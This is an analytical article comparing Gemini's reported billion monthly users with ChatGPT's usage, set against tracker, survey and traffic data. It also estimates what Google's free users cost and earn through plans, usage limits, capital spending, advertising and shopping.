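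Gemini reached one billion monthly users at almost the same time as ChatGPT reached one billion weekly users. Google spokesperson Alex Joseph said that Gemini had passed a billion the week before the 11 August announcement, according to tbreak's *ChatGPT and Gemini both cross 1 billion users*. This suggests that Google counts users over a rolling window, since a count by calendar month couldn't pass a milestone in a particular week.

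ChatGPT's growth had slowed before it reached a billion weekly users. It gained roughly 50 million weekly users a month in the first half of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025). From late February to July 2026, it grew from 900 million to a billion, a gain of about 20 million a month. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* cites a report that ChatGPT reached a billion seven months later than OpenAI had projected. The report linked the slowdown to competition and to users' dislike of GPT-5.

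Growth then sped up again. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* reports that OpenAI announced 1.2 billion weekly users at its developer conference in September. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of a November article, gives the same total and describes it as a gain of 200 million in two months. At the start of December, OpenAI put the total at over 1.2 billion, including more than 100 million paying users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Growth may have slowed again during the autumn, or OpenAI may be waiting for the next round number before it announces a new total, as Google seems to do.

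OpenAI's totals have some of the same weaknesses as Google's. Citing a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers, Radar Digital reports that the company counted signed-in users by their logins and signed-out visitors by cookies. As with Gemini, the same person could therefore be counted twice. It isn't clear when OpenAI began to include signed-out visitors in its public totals, so a change in method could account for part of ChatGPT's growth too.

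Both companies have published image totals, which allow a rough comparison of activity. ClawBeat reports that people make 1.5 billion images a week with ChatGPT. Gemini's total is more than 150 million a day, or just over a billion a week, which is about 70% of ChatGPT's. The gap may be wider for other kinds of use, because image editing is one of Gemini's main attractions.

### Estimates of app and web users

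Sensor Tower also estimates monthly users across apps and websites, trying to count each person once. Its estimates for May 2026 were more than 1.1 billion for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026). Google had announced more than 900 million Gemini users that month, so Sensor Tower's Gemini estimate was at least a quarter lower.

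Voice commands could explain part of the difference. Because the Google app hosts the assistant on Android, someone who uses it only to set timers may never open the Gemini app. If Sensor Tower misses such people, the gap of about 240 million gives a rough idea of how many there are, though it would also include people who use Gemini only in Chrome or a car, and any error in the estimate.

The two companies' figures for ChatGPT are more consistent. OpenAI's weekly total was between 900 million and a billion in May. Combined with Sensor Tower's monthly estimate, that would mean 80% to 90% of ChatGPT's monthly users used it in a typical week, compared with roughly 40% to 66% for Gemini, based on the estimates above. Duplicate accounts and cookies could inflate ChatGPT's percentage, but its users probably do return more often than Gemini's.

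ChatGPT's market share, as measured by Sensor Tower, fell from 65.3% in December 2024 to 52.8% a year later and 46.4% in May 2026, according to Digital Applied (2026). EMARKETER's *ChatGPT's market share decline marks AI's shift from models to distribution* gives Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3% for May. Dividing each product's users by its share gives a total of about 2.4 billion, which matches the three estimates only if someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini counts once for each. ChatGPT's share can therefore fall when its users add a second assistant, even if none of them stop using ChatGPT.

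Sensor Tower (2026) projected that people would spend 36 billion hours in generative AI apps in the first half of 2026, up from 17.2 billion a year earlier. An app's share of that time could therefore fall even as people spent more hours in it.

Another app tracker, Apptopia, found an even steeper decline, with ChatGPT's share of the app market falling from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*). In December 2025, Sensor Tower still put ChatGPT's share above 50%. The two companies measure different things, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact percentages.

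Gemini users also spend less time in the app, averaging about 11 minutes a day in November 2025 compared with 17 for ChatGPT users, according to Epoch AI. But Gemini's average had more than doubled since March, while ChatGPT's had risen by about 6%.

### Web traffic

Similarweb estimated that Gemini's share of worldwide traffic to AI sites rose by 1.8 percentage points in one month in spring 2026, while Claude's rose by 2.9 points to 8.9% (PPC Land, *ChatGPT drops to 52.7% as Claude triples its AI traffic share*).

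These figures leave out visits through apps, which is a serious limitation. *Five Percent*, by the marketing firm Graphite, estimates that 83% of AI use worldwide, and 75% in the United States, takes place in mobile apps. Epoch AI found that ChatGPT's web traffic grew only about 1.5-fold in the year to November 2025, while its weekly users roughly tripled over a similar period.

One advantage of using web traffic to study Gemini is that accidental activations on Android phones don't count as website visits. Epoch AI found that Gemini's web traffic grew somewhat in the autumn of 2025, while ChatGPT's was flat.

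### Prompts and conversations in the United States

Comscore found that Gemini's share of the prompts people in the US send to AI assistants rose from 17% in January 2026 to 30% in June, while ChatGPT's fell from 70% to 50% and Claude's rose from 2% to 11%. Guaglione (2026) reported in *Comscore data shows how AI discovery is splintering beyond ChatGPT* that the data came from 500,000 to a million people who had agreed to take part.

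Rijo noted that Comscore published no margins of error for the shares, but with so many participants, chance is a smaller problem than who takes part. People who let a company record what they do online may use AI differently from everyone else. Counting prompts also gives more weight to heavy users.

ChatGPT may have received more prompts in June than in January even though its share fell from 70% to 50%. That would have happened if the total number of prompts rose by more than 40%. Guaglione reported that overall use was growing, but not by how much.

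On desktop computers, however, ChatGPT use fell from 244 million conversations in March 2026, according to Rallies' *Comscore Reports 1,858% Claude Growth and 55% ChatGPT Conversation Increase*, to 168 million in June, according to Keys (2026), in *Comscore*. Keys reported that Gemini conversations rose from 8 million in June 2025 to 89 million in June 2026, but that growth slowed in early summer. Claude's conversations fell from nearly 40 million in April to 22.3 million in June. The end of the school year may have affected all three, so comparing June with the previous June is safer than comparing it with March.

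Conversations on ChatGPT and Gemini are about equally long. In March, people averaged 4.9 prompts per conversation on ChatGPT and 4.6 on Gemini, according to Comscore (2026). Comparing use of the two assistants by conversations therefore gives much the same result as comparing it by prompts.

### Surveys

In a poll that Epoch AI conducted with Blue Rose Research in late 2025, about 35% of US registered voters said they had used ChatGPT in the past week and 24% said they had used Gemini. A survey can cover apps, websites and voice at once, but it relies on people remembering what they used.

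The 24% could be too low if some people who say "Hey Google" don't know that Gemini is answering, or too high if others counted AI answers in Google Search as Gemini. The poll also didn't cover other countries. Epoch AI noted that India has more than twice as many ChatGPT users as the United States, and that Gemini's daily users in India grew by 15% in November 2025.

YouGov asked Americans who had used generative AI in the past 30 days which tool they preferred. In July 2026, 33.7% chose ChatGPT and 18.2% chose Gemini, according to EMARKETER's *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead*. Gemini had gained 6.8 percentage points since February and ChatGPT had lost 5.9.

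### Where the measurements agree

All these methods put Gemini second to ChatGPT, and most put it at between half and 70% of ChatGPT's level.

| Measure | Gemini | ChatGPT | Gemini as a percentage of ChatGPT | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in the past week, US voters, late 2025 | 24% | 35% | 69% | Epoch AI |
| Desktop visitors, March 2026 | 30 million | 87 million | 34% | Comscore, in Rallies |
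| Monthly users worldwide, May 2026 | 662 million | 1.1 billion | 60% | Sensor Tower, in Tech Newsday |
| Share of US prompts, June 2026 | 30% | 50% | 60% | Comscore, in Guaglione |
| Desktop conversations, June 2026 | 89 million | 168 million | 53% | Comscore, in Keys |
| Preferred AI tool, US users, July 2026 | 18.2% | 33.7% | 54% | YouGov, in EMARKETER |

The agreement between rows is stronger evidence than any single row, because the methods have different weaknesses. Surveys depend on memory, while app trackers may miss voice commands that people could mention in a survey. Most of the rows cover only the United States, though, where iPhones are more common than they are worldwide. Gemini may compare better with ChatGPT in countries where nearly everyone has an Android phone.

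### Assistants inside other products

Meta AI, the assistant in WhatsApp, Instagram and Messenger, reached a billion monthly users more than a year before Gemini. It had nearly 500 million in September 2024, according to Schoon. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told shareholders in 2025 that a billion people used it each month. eNCA's *Meta AI bot used a billion times monthly* noted that it was unclear how many of them had sought out the chatbot and how many had come across it in an app they already used.

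By July 2026, 3.6 billion people used at least one of Meta's apps every day, according to Meta (2026), so the company can put Meta AI in front of a huge audience. Epoch AI wrote that some of Meta AI's billion users may have triggered it once by accident. In Epoch AI's US poll, Meta AI was far behind both ChatGPT and Gemini, although the poll didn't cover the countries where WhatsApp is most popular.

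Microsoft's Copilot, which is included with Windows, also shows that a built-in assistant can get many visits without becoming people's first choice. Rallies reported that Copilot had 44 million desktop visitors in March 2026, compared with Gemini's 30 million. But only 8.2% of the people in YouGov's July survey preferred Copilot, less than half of Gemini's share.

Gemini also benefits from being built in, but its results in the US surveys are much stronger than those of Meta AI or Copilot. A billion monthly users would be weak evidence of regular use on its own, but the survey results make it more convincing.

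### Is Gemini catching up?

Gemini's growth on desktop computers is probably the best evidence that it is catching up with ChatGPT. Comscore's count of its desktop conversations rose elevenfold in a year, and Gemini's role as the default assistant on Android phones can't have directly produced those conversations. A rise in conversations is also better evidence than a rise in the number of people who opened an app, because it shows people asking for something.

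Gemini's daily users also grew faster than its monthly ones, people spent more time in the app, and more Americans came to prefer it. These figures would probably not all have risen together if default placement had brought in only people who opened Gemini by accident. Google can also keep reaching people through its other products. EMARKETER argued that companies with their own search engines, operating systems and office software can offer things that ChatGPT can't offer at the same scale.

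ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users when Gemini had just reached a billion monthly users. On the estimate above, Gemini had at most 945 million weekly users in July. Its fast percentage growth is partly due to its low starting base. Gemini gained an impressive 81 million desktop conversations in a year, but ChatGPT still had 79 million more than Gemini at the end of that year.

Between January and June, ChatGPT's share of US prompts fell by 20 percentage points, while Gemini's rose by 13 and Claude's by 9. ChatGPT's decline therefore reflects competition from Claude as well as Gemini.

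ChatGPT users who stay also seem to become more active. Friar (2026) wrote in *The Work Now Within Reach* that people sent about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month. If that average leaves out people who quit, part of the increase comes from lighter users leaving.

The most important evidence against Gemini may be ChatGPT's growth since July. ChatGPT gained about 200 million weekly users between July and its September announcement, far more than the 50 million monthly users Google's rounded figures show Gemini gaining between July and October. Gemini could have gained many more than 50 million, because Google's "1B+" has no upper limit. But the outside measurements that show Gemini closing the gap all end in July or earlier.

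Gemini gained on ChatGPT between early 2025 and the middle of 2026, but it is uncertain whether this has continued. The Next Web suggested that a weekly total from Google would be the next honest comparison, and that continuing to publish only monthly totals would itself be revealing. Google may also be keeping to monthly totals so that people can compare them with its earlier ones, although it could publish both monthly and weekly totals.

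## What free users cost and what Google earns from them

Every request to the Gemini app costs Google money, so someone who uses it daily is more expensive to serve than someone who sets one timer a month. Google has not published what it spends on the app's users or earns from them, but its prices, plan limits and financial accounts allow rough estimates.

### Why each answer costs money

When someone opens a saved photo or an old email, Google's servers mostly find and send something that already exists. Gemini has to compute a new answer token by token, so a long answer takes more computation than a short one. It also has to process the question, the earlier conversation and any attached files. Adding a user to an older app can cost little more than storage and data transfer, while Gemini's costs rise with every question.

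The amount of computation also depends on the type of request. In Gemini Live, the model has to process pauses and background noise as well as speech, and camera images add to the computation. Making images, music and videos generally takes much more computation than writing a short reply. Google's *Changes to Gemini model access and limits* describes these as premium features that use up a person's allowance faster.

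In August 2025, Google estimated that the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, one thirty-third of the amount a year earlier. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about 0.0024 cents. The estimate leaves out the energy used to train the models. Because it is a median, it also reflects little of the electricity used by the most demanding prompts, which could make the average much higher.

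Google's prices for developers give a broader idea of cost, since they have to cover chips and buildings as well as electricity. In July 2026, Google charged $7.50 per million output tokens for Gemini 3.6 Flash, down from $9 for the previous version, according to The Next Web's *Google shipped three cheap Gemini models and a Mythos rival*. The new model also uses up to 17% fewer output tokens, so the output for the same job could cost about 31% less.

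At that price, an answer of 400 tokens, or roughly 300 words, costs 0.3 cents. If a billion people each asked for 30 such answers a month, the answers would cost $90 million a month, or about $1.1 billion a year, which is about $1.10 per person per year.

This is an illustration, not an estimate of Google's actual bill. It could be too low because it leaves out the cost of reading the question and the earlier conversation, any reasoning before the answer, and all images and video. But developers' prices may include a profit for Google, and free users now get a cheaper model than 3.6 Flash, so the figure could also be too high. Still, it suggests that a company of Google's size can afford short written answers, and that heavy users and expensive features are the larger risk.

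Pichai also said in July that AI Mode responses in Search cost less than at any time since launch because of engineering and hardware improvements, but he gave no amount. PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini Flash prices* reported that Google has also moved Search to models designed for speed and low cost. AI Mode queries are about three times as long as ordinary searches, so small savings on each one add up. The Gemini app probably benefits from the same improvements, though Google has not published a similar figure for it.

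### Paid plans

Google sells three plans for consumers. The table lists the models and limits from Google's help page alongside US prices. The AI Plus and AI Ultra prices come from SiliconANGLE's August report, and the AI Pro price is from the plan's launch in 2025.

| Plan | Price per month | Models since October 2026 | Usage limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | Free | Flash-Lite | Standard |
| AI Plus | From $7.99 | Flash-Lite and Flash | 2 times the standard limit |
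| AI Pro | $19.99 at launch | Flash-Lite, Flash and Pro | 4 times the standard limit |
| AI Ultra | $100, probably for the lower of two levels | Flash-Lite, Flash and Pro | 5 or 20 times the AI Pro limit |

Reports differ on the price of Google's most expensive AI plan. SiliconANGLE wrote that the plans "run to $100 a month", but Google charged $249.99 a month for AI Ultra when the plan launched in May 2025. Google now offers two levels of AI Ultra, one with four times the allowance of the other, so $100 is probably the price of the lower level, and the higher level probably costs more.

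Revenue from the plans depends on the number of subscribers, which Google doesn't publish. According to OpenAI's latest figures, about 8% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay. If the same share of Gemini's billion monthly users paid $7.99 a month, Google would receive about $7.7 billion a year. The true share could well be lower, because so many people came to Gemini through their phone's default settings and use it only occasionally. Some subscribers also have a free or discounted plan.

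Even $7.7 billion would be small for Google, whose "Search and other" business earned $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Subscriptions could still cover the cost of a lot of free use. In the earlier illustration, about 11 million people on the cheapest plan, just over 1% of users, would pay for everyone's written answers.

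### How Google limits free use

In May 2026, Google introduced limits based on how much computation people use. Each person's allowance refreshes every five hours until they reach a weekly limit. Difficult questions and long chats use more of the allowance than simple requests, as do higher effort levels, which users can choose for a model. The limits restrict how much a free user who makes videos all day can cost Google, but someone who asks a few short questions may never notice them.

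Google went further on 9 October, when it limited free personal accounts to Flash-Lite. AI Plus subscribers lost Pro but kept Flash, on dates Google said it would email to them. Rijo noted that Google gave no reason in its help pages. The most obvious reason is to save computing power, but the change also gives people more incentive to subscribe.

It is not entirely clear which version of Flash-Lite free users received, because the help page doesn't give a version number. Mehta (2026), in *Google is downgrading Gemini for users on budget plans*, identified it as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but Axios reported in *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026) that Google had released a newer version, 3.5 Flash-Lite, in July.

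Free users also missed out on Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released to subscribers on the two higher plans four days after the cuts.

The cuts' effect on use is unknown. Alphabet's October results covered the quarter that ended on 30 September, before the cuts, and the "1B+" on its slides is too vague to show a small change. People who mostly set timers may not notice a weaker model, but students and programmers are more likely to, and they could pay, use Gemini less or switch to another assistant. Requests could therefore fall while revenue rises, and the monthly user total might not show either change.

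### Capital spending and the app

Alphabet expects to spend between $195 billion and $205 billion on capital investment in 2026, mainly on data centres and their equipment. The Gemini app accounts for only part of this spending, and nobody outside Google knows how much. The midpoint of the total works out to $200 for each of the app's billion users, nearly 200 times the cost of written answers in the illustration above.

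The same infrastructure also runs AI in Search and trains new models, and Google rents much of it to other companies through Google Cloud. Google Cloud's revenue in the third quarter was $30.71 billion, more than twice as much as a year earlier, and its operating profit was $11.12 billion. Rijo reported that Alphabet's quarterly filing lists $567.7 billion that customers have agreed to pay in future. Much of the new equipment is therefore for paying businesses rather than people who use Gemini for free.

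Buildings and chips also last several years, so one year's spending on them shouldn't all be counted as the cost of serving that year's users. Alphabet spent another $7.7 billion on shared AI research in the third quarter, 71% more than a year earlier. That research benefits Search and Cloud as well as the Gemini app.

Serving free users also has an opportunity cost that doesn't appear in the accounts. Pichai said in July that Google still couldn't supply enough computing power to meet demand for its models. When capacity is short, a chip that answers free questions is unavailable to a business that would pay for it. The October cuts make particular sense during a shortage because a smaller model lets the same chips answer more people.

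### Advertising

Google earns most of its money from ads, but the Gemini app had none as of 6 December 2026 (Zoltan, 2026, *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?*). Over the past year, Google's executives have become more open to adding them.

In December 2025, a report based on anonymous sources said that Google had told advertisers it planned to put ads in Gemini in 2026. According to PPC Land's *Google denies Gemini ads despite advertiser briefings on 2026 rollout*, Dan Taylor, Google's vice president of global ads, called the claims inaccurate and wrote on X that there were "no current plans" to put ads in the app. Some marketers noticed the word "current". By April 2026, Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, was open to ads in the app and suggested that formats that worked in AI Mode could also work there.

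A job advertisement found by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism later showed that Google was preparing to put ads in Gemini. Google DeepMind was looking for an engineering director to build them into the app, according to Horne (2026) in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*. The director's team would develop models that use clues from several messages to recognise when someone may want to buy something, and then match that person with an advertiser's offer.

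For example, someone might mention a sore knee, ask for a marathon training plan and then ask how long running shoes last. Together, these messages suggest that an ad for shoes might work, even though the person never asked to buy any. A series of searches can reveal the same interest, but people often tell a chatbot more about their reasons and circumstances, which makes the ads potentially more valuable and more intrusive.

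After the Bureau contacted Google, the company changed "GeminiApp Ads" in the job title to "GeminiApp Monetization" but left the description unchanged. A spokesperson declined to comment and referred the Bureau to the company's remarks in April. In *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app*, Adegbola (2026) treated the vacancy as a sign that ads were coming. The vacancy is good evidence that Google intends to build them, but Google has not announced a date or said whether subscribers would see them.

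The ads in Google's AI Mode suggest what ads in Gemini might look like. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that in October Google extended AI Mode ads to ten more countries, including India, Australia and Canada. In the United States, Google also began showing ads after follow-up questions, which is close to how ads would work in a longer Gemini conversation. Google promises to label the ads clearly.

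Google also changed its privacy policy that month so that information from Gmail, Photos and Drive can influence AI Mode ads if someone has connected those services, according to *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads* (Osmundson, 2026). People can connect some of the same services to the Gemini app. The change doesn't affect Google's policy of not using Gemini chats to show ads, but it shows that Google is willing to use personal data for ads in a similar product.

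OpenAI already shows ads in ChatGPT to users of its free plan and of Go, a cheap paid plan. By early December these ads were earning at a rate of $3 billion a year, according to Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT Ads hits $3 billion annualized revenue run rate* (2026). That is about $2.50 a year for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. If Google earned the same from each of Gemini's monthly users, it would receive $2.5 billion a year, more than twice the cost of written answers in the earlier illustration. It might earn less, because Gemini's users probably return less often and would see fewer ads.

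Meta uses people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram, so it can earn from a chat without putting an ad in it. Google could in principle do the same with ads on YouTube or in Search, but it would have to abandon its current policy on Gemini chats, and users might be less willing to confide in the app.

### Shopping and Google's other services

Google can also earn when an assistant helps someone buy something. Its Direct Offers pilot, which began in January 2026, lets brands such as Gap and L'Oréal present deals to people who are comparing products. Google has since said brands will be able to add giveaways and local coupons. In May, it presented a shopping cart that automatically shows promotions. These products are part of Google's wider advertising and shopping business, and Google has not reported any income from them in the Gemini app.

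The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that Gemini can look up fares and rooms directly in Google Flights and Google Hotels. If someone plans a trip in the app and then books through one of those services, Google may earn money from the booking even though the conversation had no ads. Google may also earn money when someone follows a link from an ad-free Gemini conversation to a YouTube video.

A free user's value to Google therefore depends on what that person would have done without Gemini. If they would have used ChatGPT, Google keeps a potential customer at a small cost. If they would have searched Google for "hotels in Lisbon", the company may lose a profitable ad click and also pay to compute the answer.

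Google's recent results give some reason to worry about the second case. Revenue from Search and other advertising grew by 19% in the first quarter of 2026, 17% in the second and 12% in the third, compared with a year earlier. Yet Pichai said in October that search queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years. Google therefore seems to be having more trouble turning extra queries into revenue. AI answers within Search are a more likely cause than the Gemini app, but the app could cause the same problem if people move to it before it has ads.

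### An asset or an expense?

Optimists think Google can keep an audience of a billion users at low cost until it decides how to charge for it. In October, Pichai described a similar order for AI in Search, with the experience coming first, "followed by monetization". The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in May that OpenAI and Anthropic were still losing money, while Google's advertising revenue was growing. Gary Rivlin, who has written a book about the AI industry, said in the article that he would bet on Google as the "biggest winner of AI". The analyst Carolina Milanesi emphasised how easily people come across Gemini in products they already use.

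Others think Alphabet is spending money faster than it can earn it. The company invested $51 billion in the third quarter, and its free cash flow, the money left from its operations after such investment, turned negative. In *Alphabet* (2026), marktEINBLICKE asked whether a business that generated a lot of cash was becoming an AI company that needs a lot of capital. Alphabet has also committed to $924.4 billion of future purchases, which Rijo says include chips, servers, electricity and video rights.

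Alphabet's shares fell by about 10% after its October results, although it announced the billion Gemini users in them. מנדזיצקי (2026) reported the fall in *הכנסות גוגל זינקו ב-25%, אבל המניה צנחה ב-10%* and pointed to negative cash flow, a loss on Google's stake in SpaceX and lower earnings from AI Mode. None of these is specific to the Gemini app, so the fall doesn't show that investors regard its users as a burden. Alphabet's operating profit rose by 30% to $40.58 billion, so it can keep paying for free users for a long time if it chooses to.
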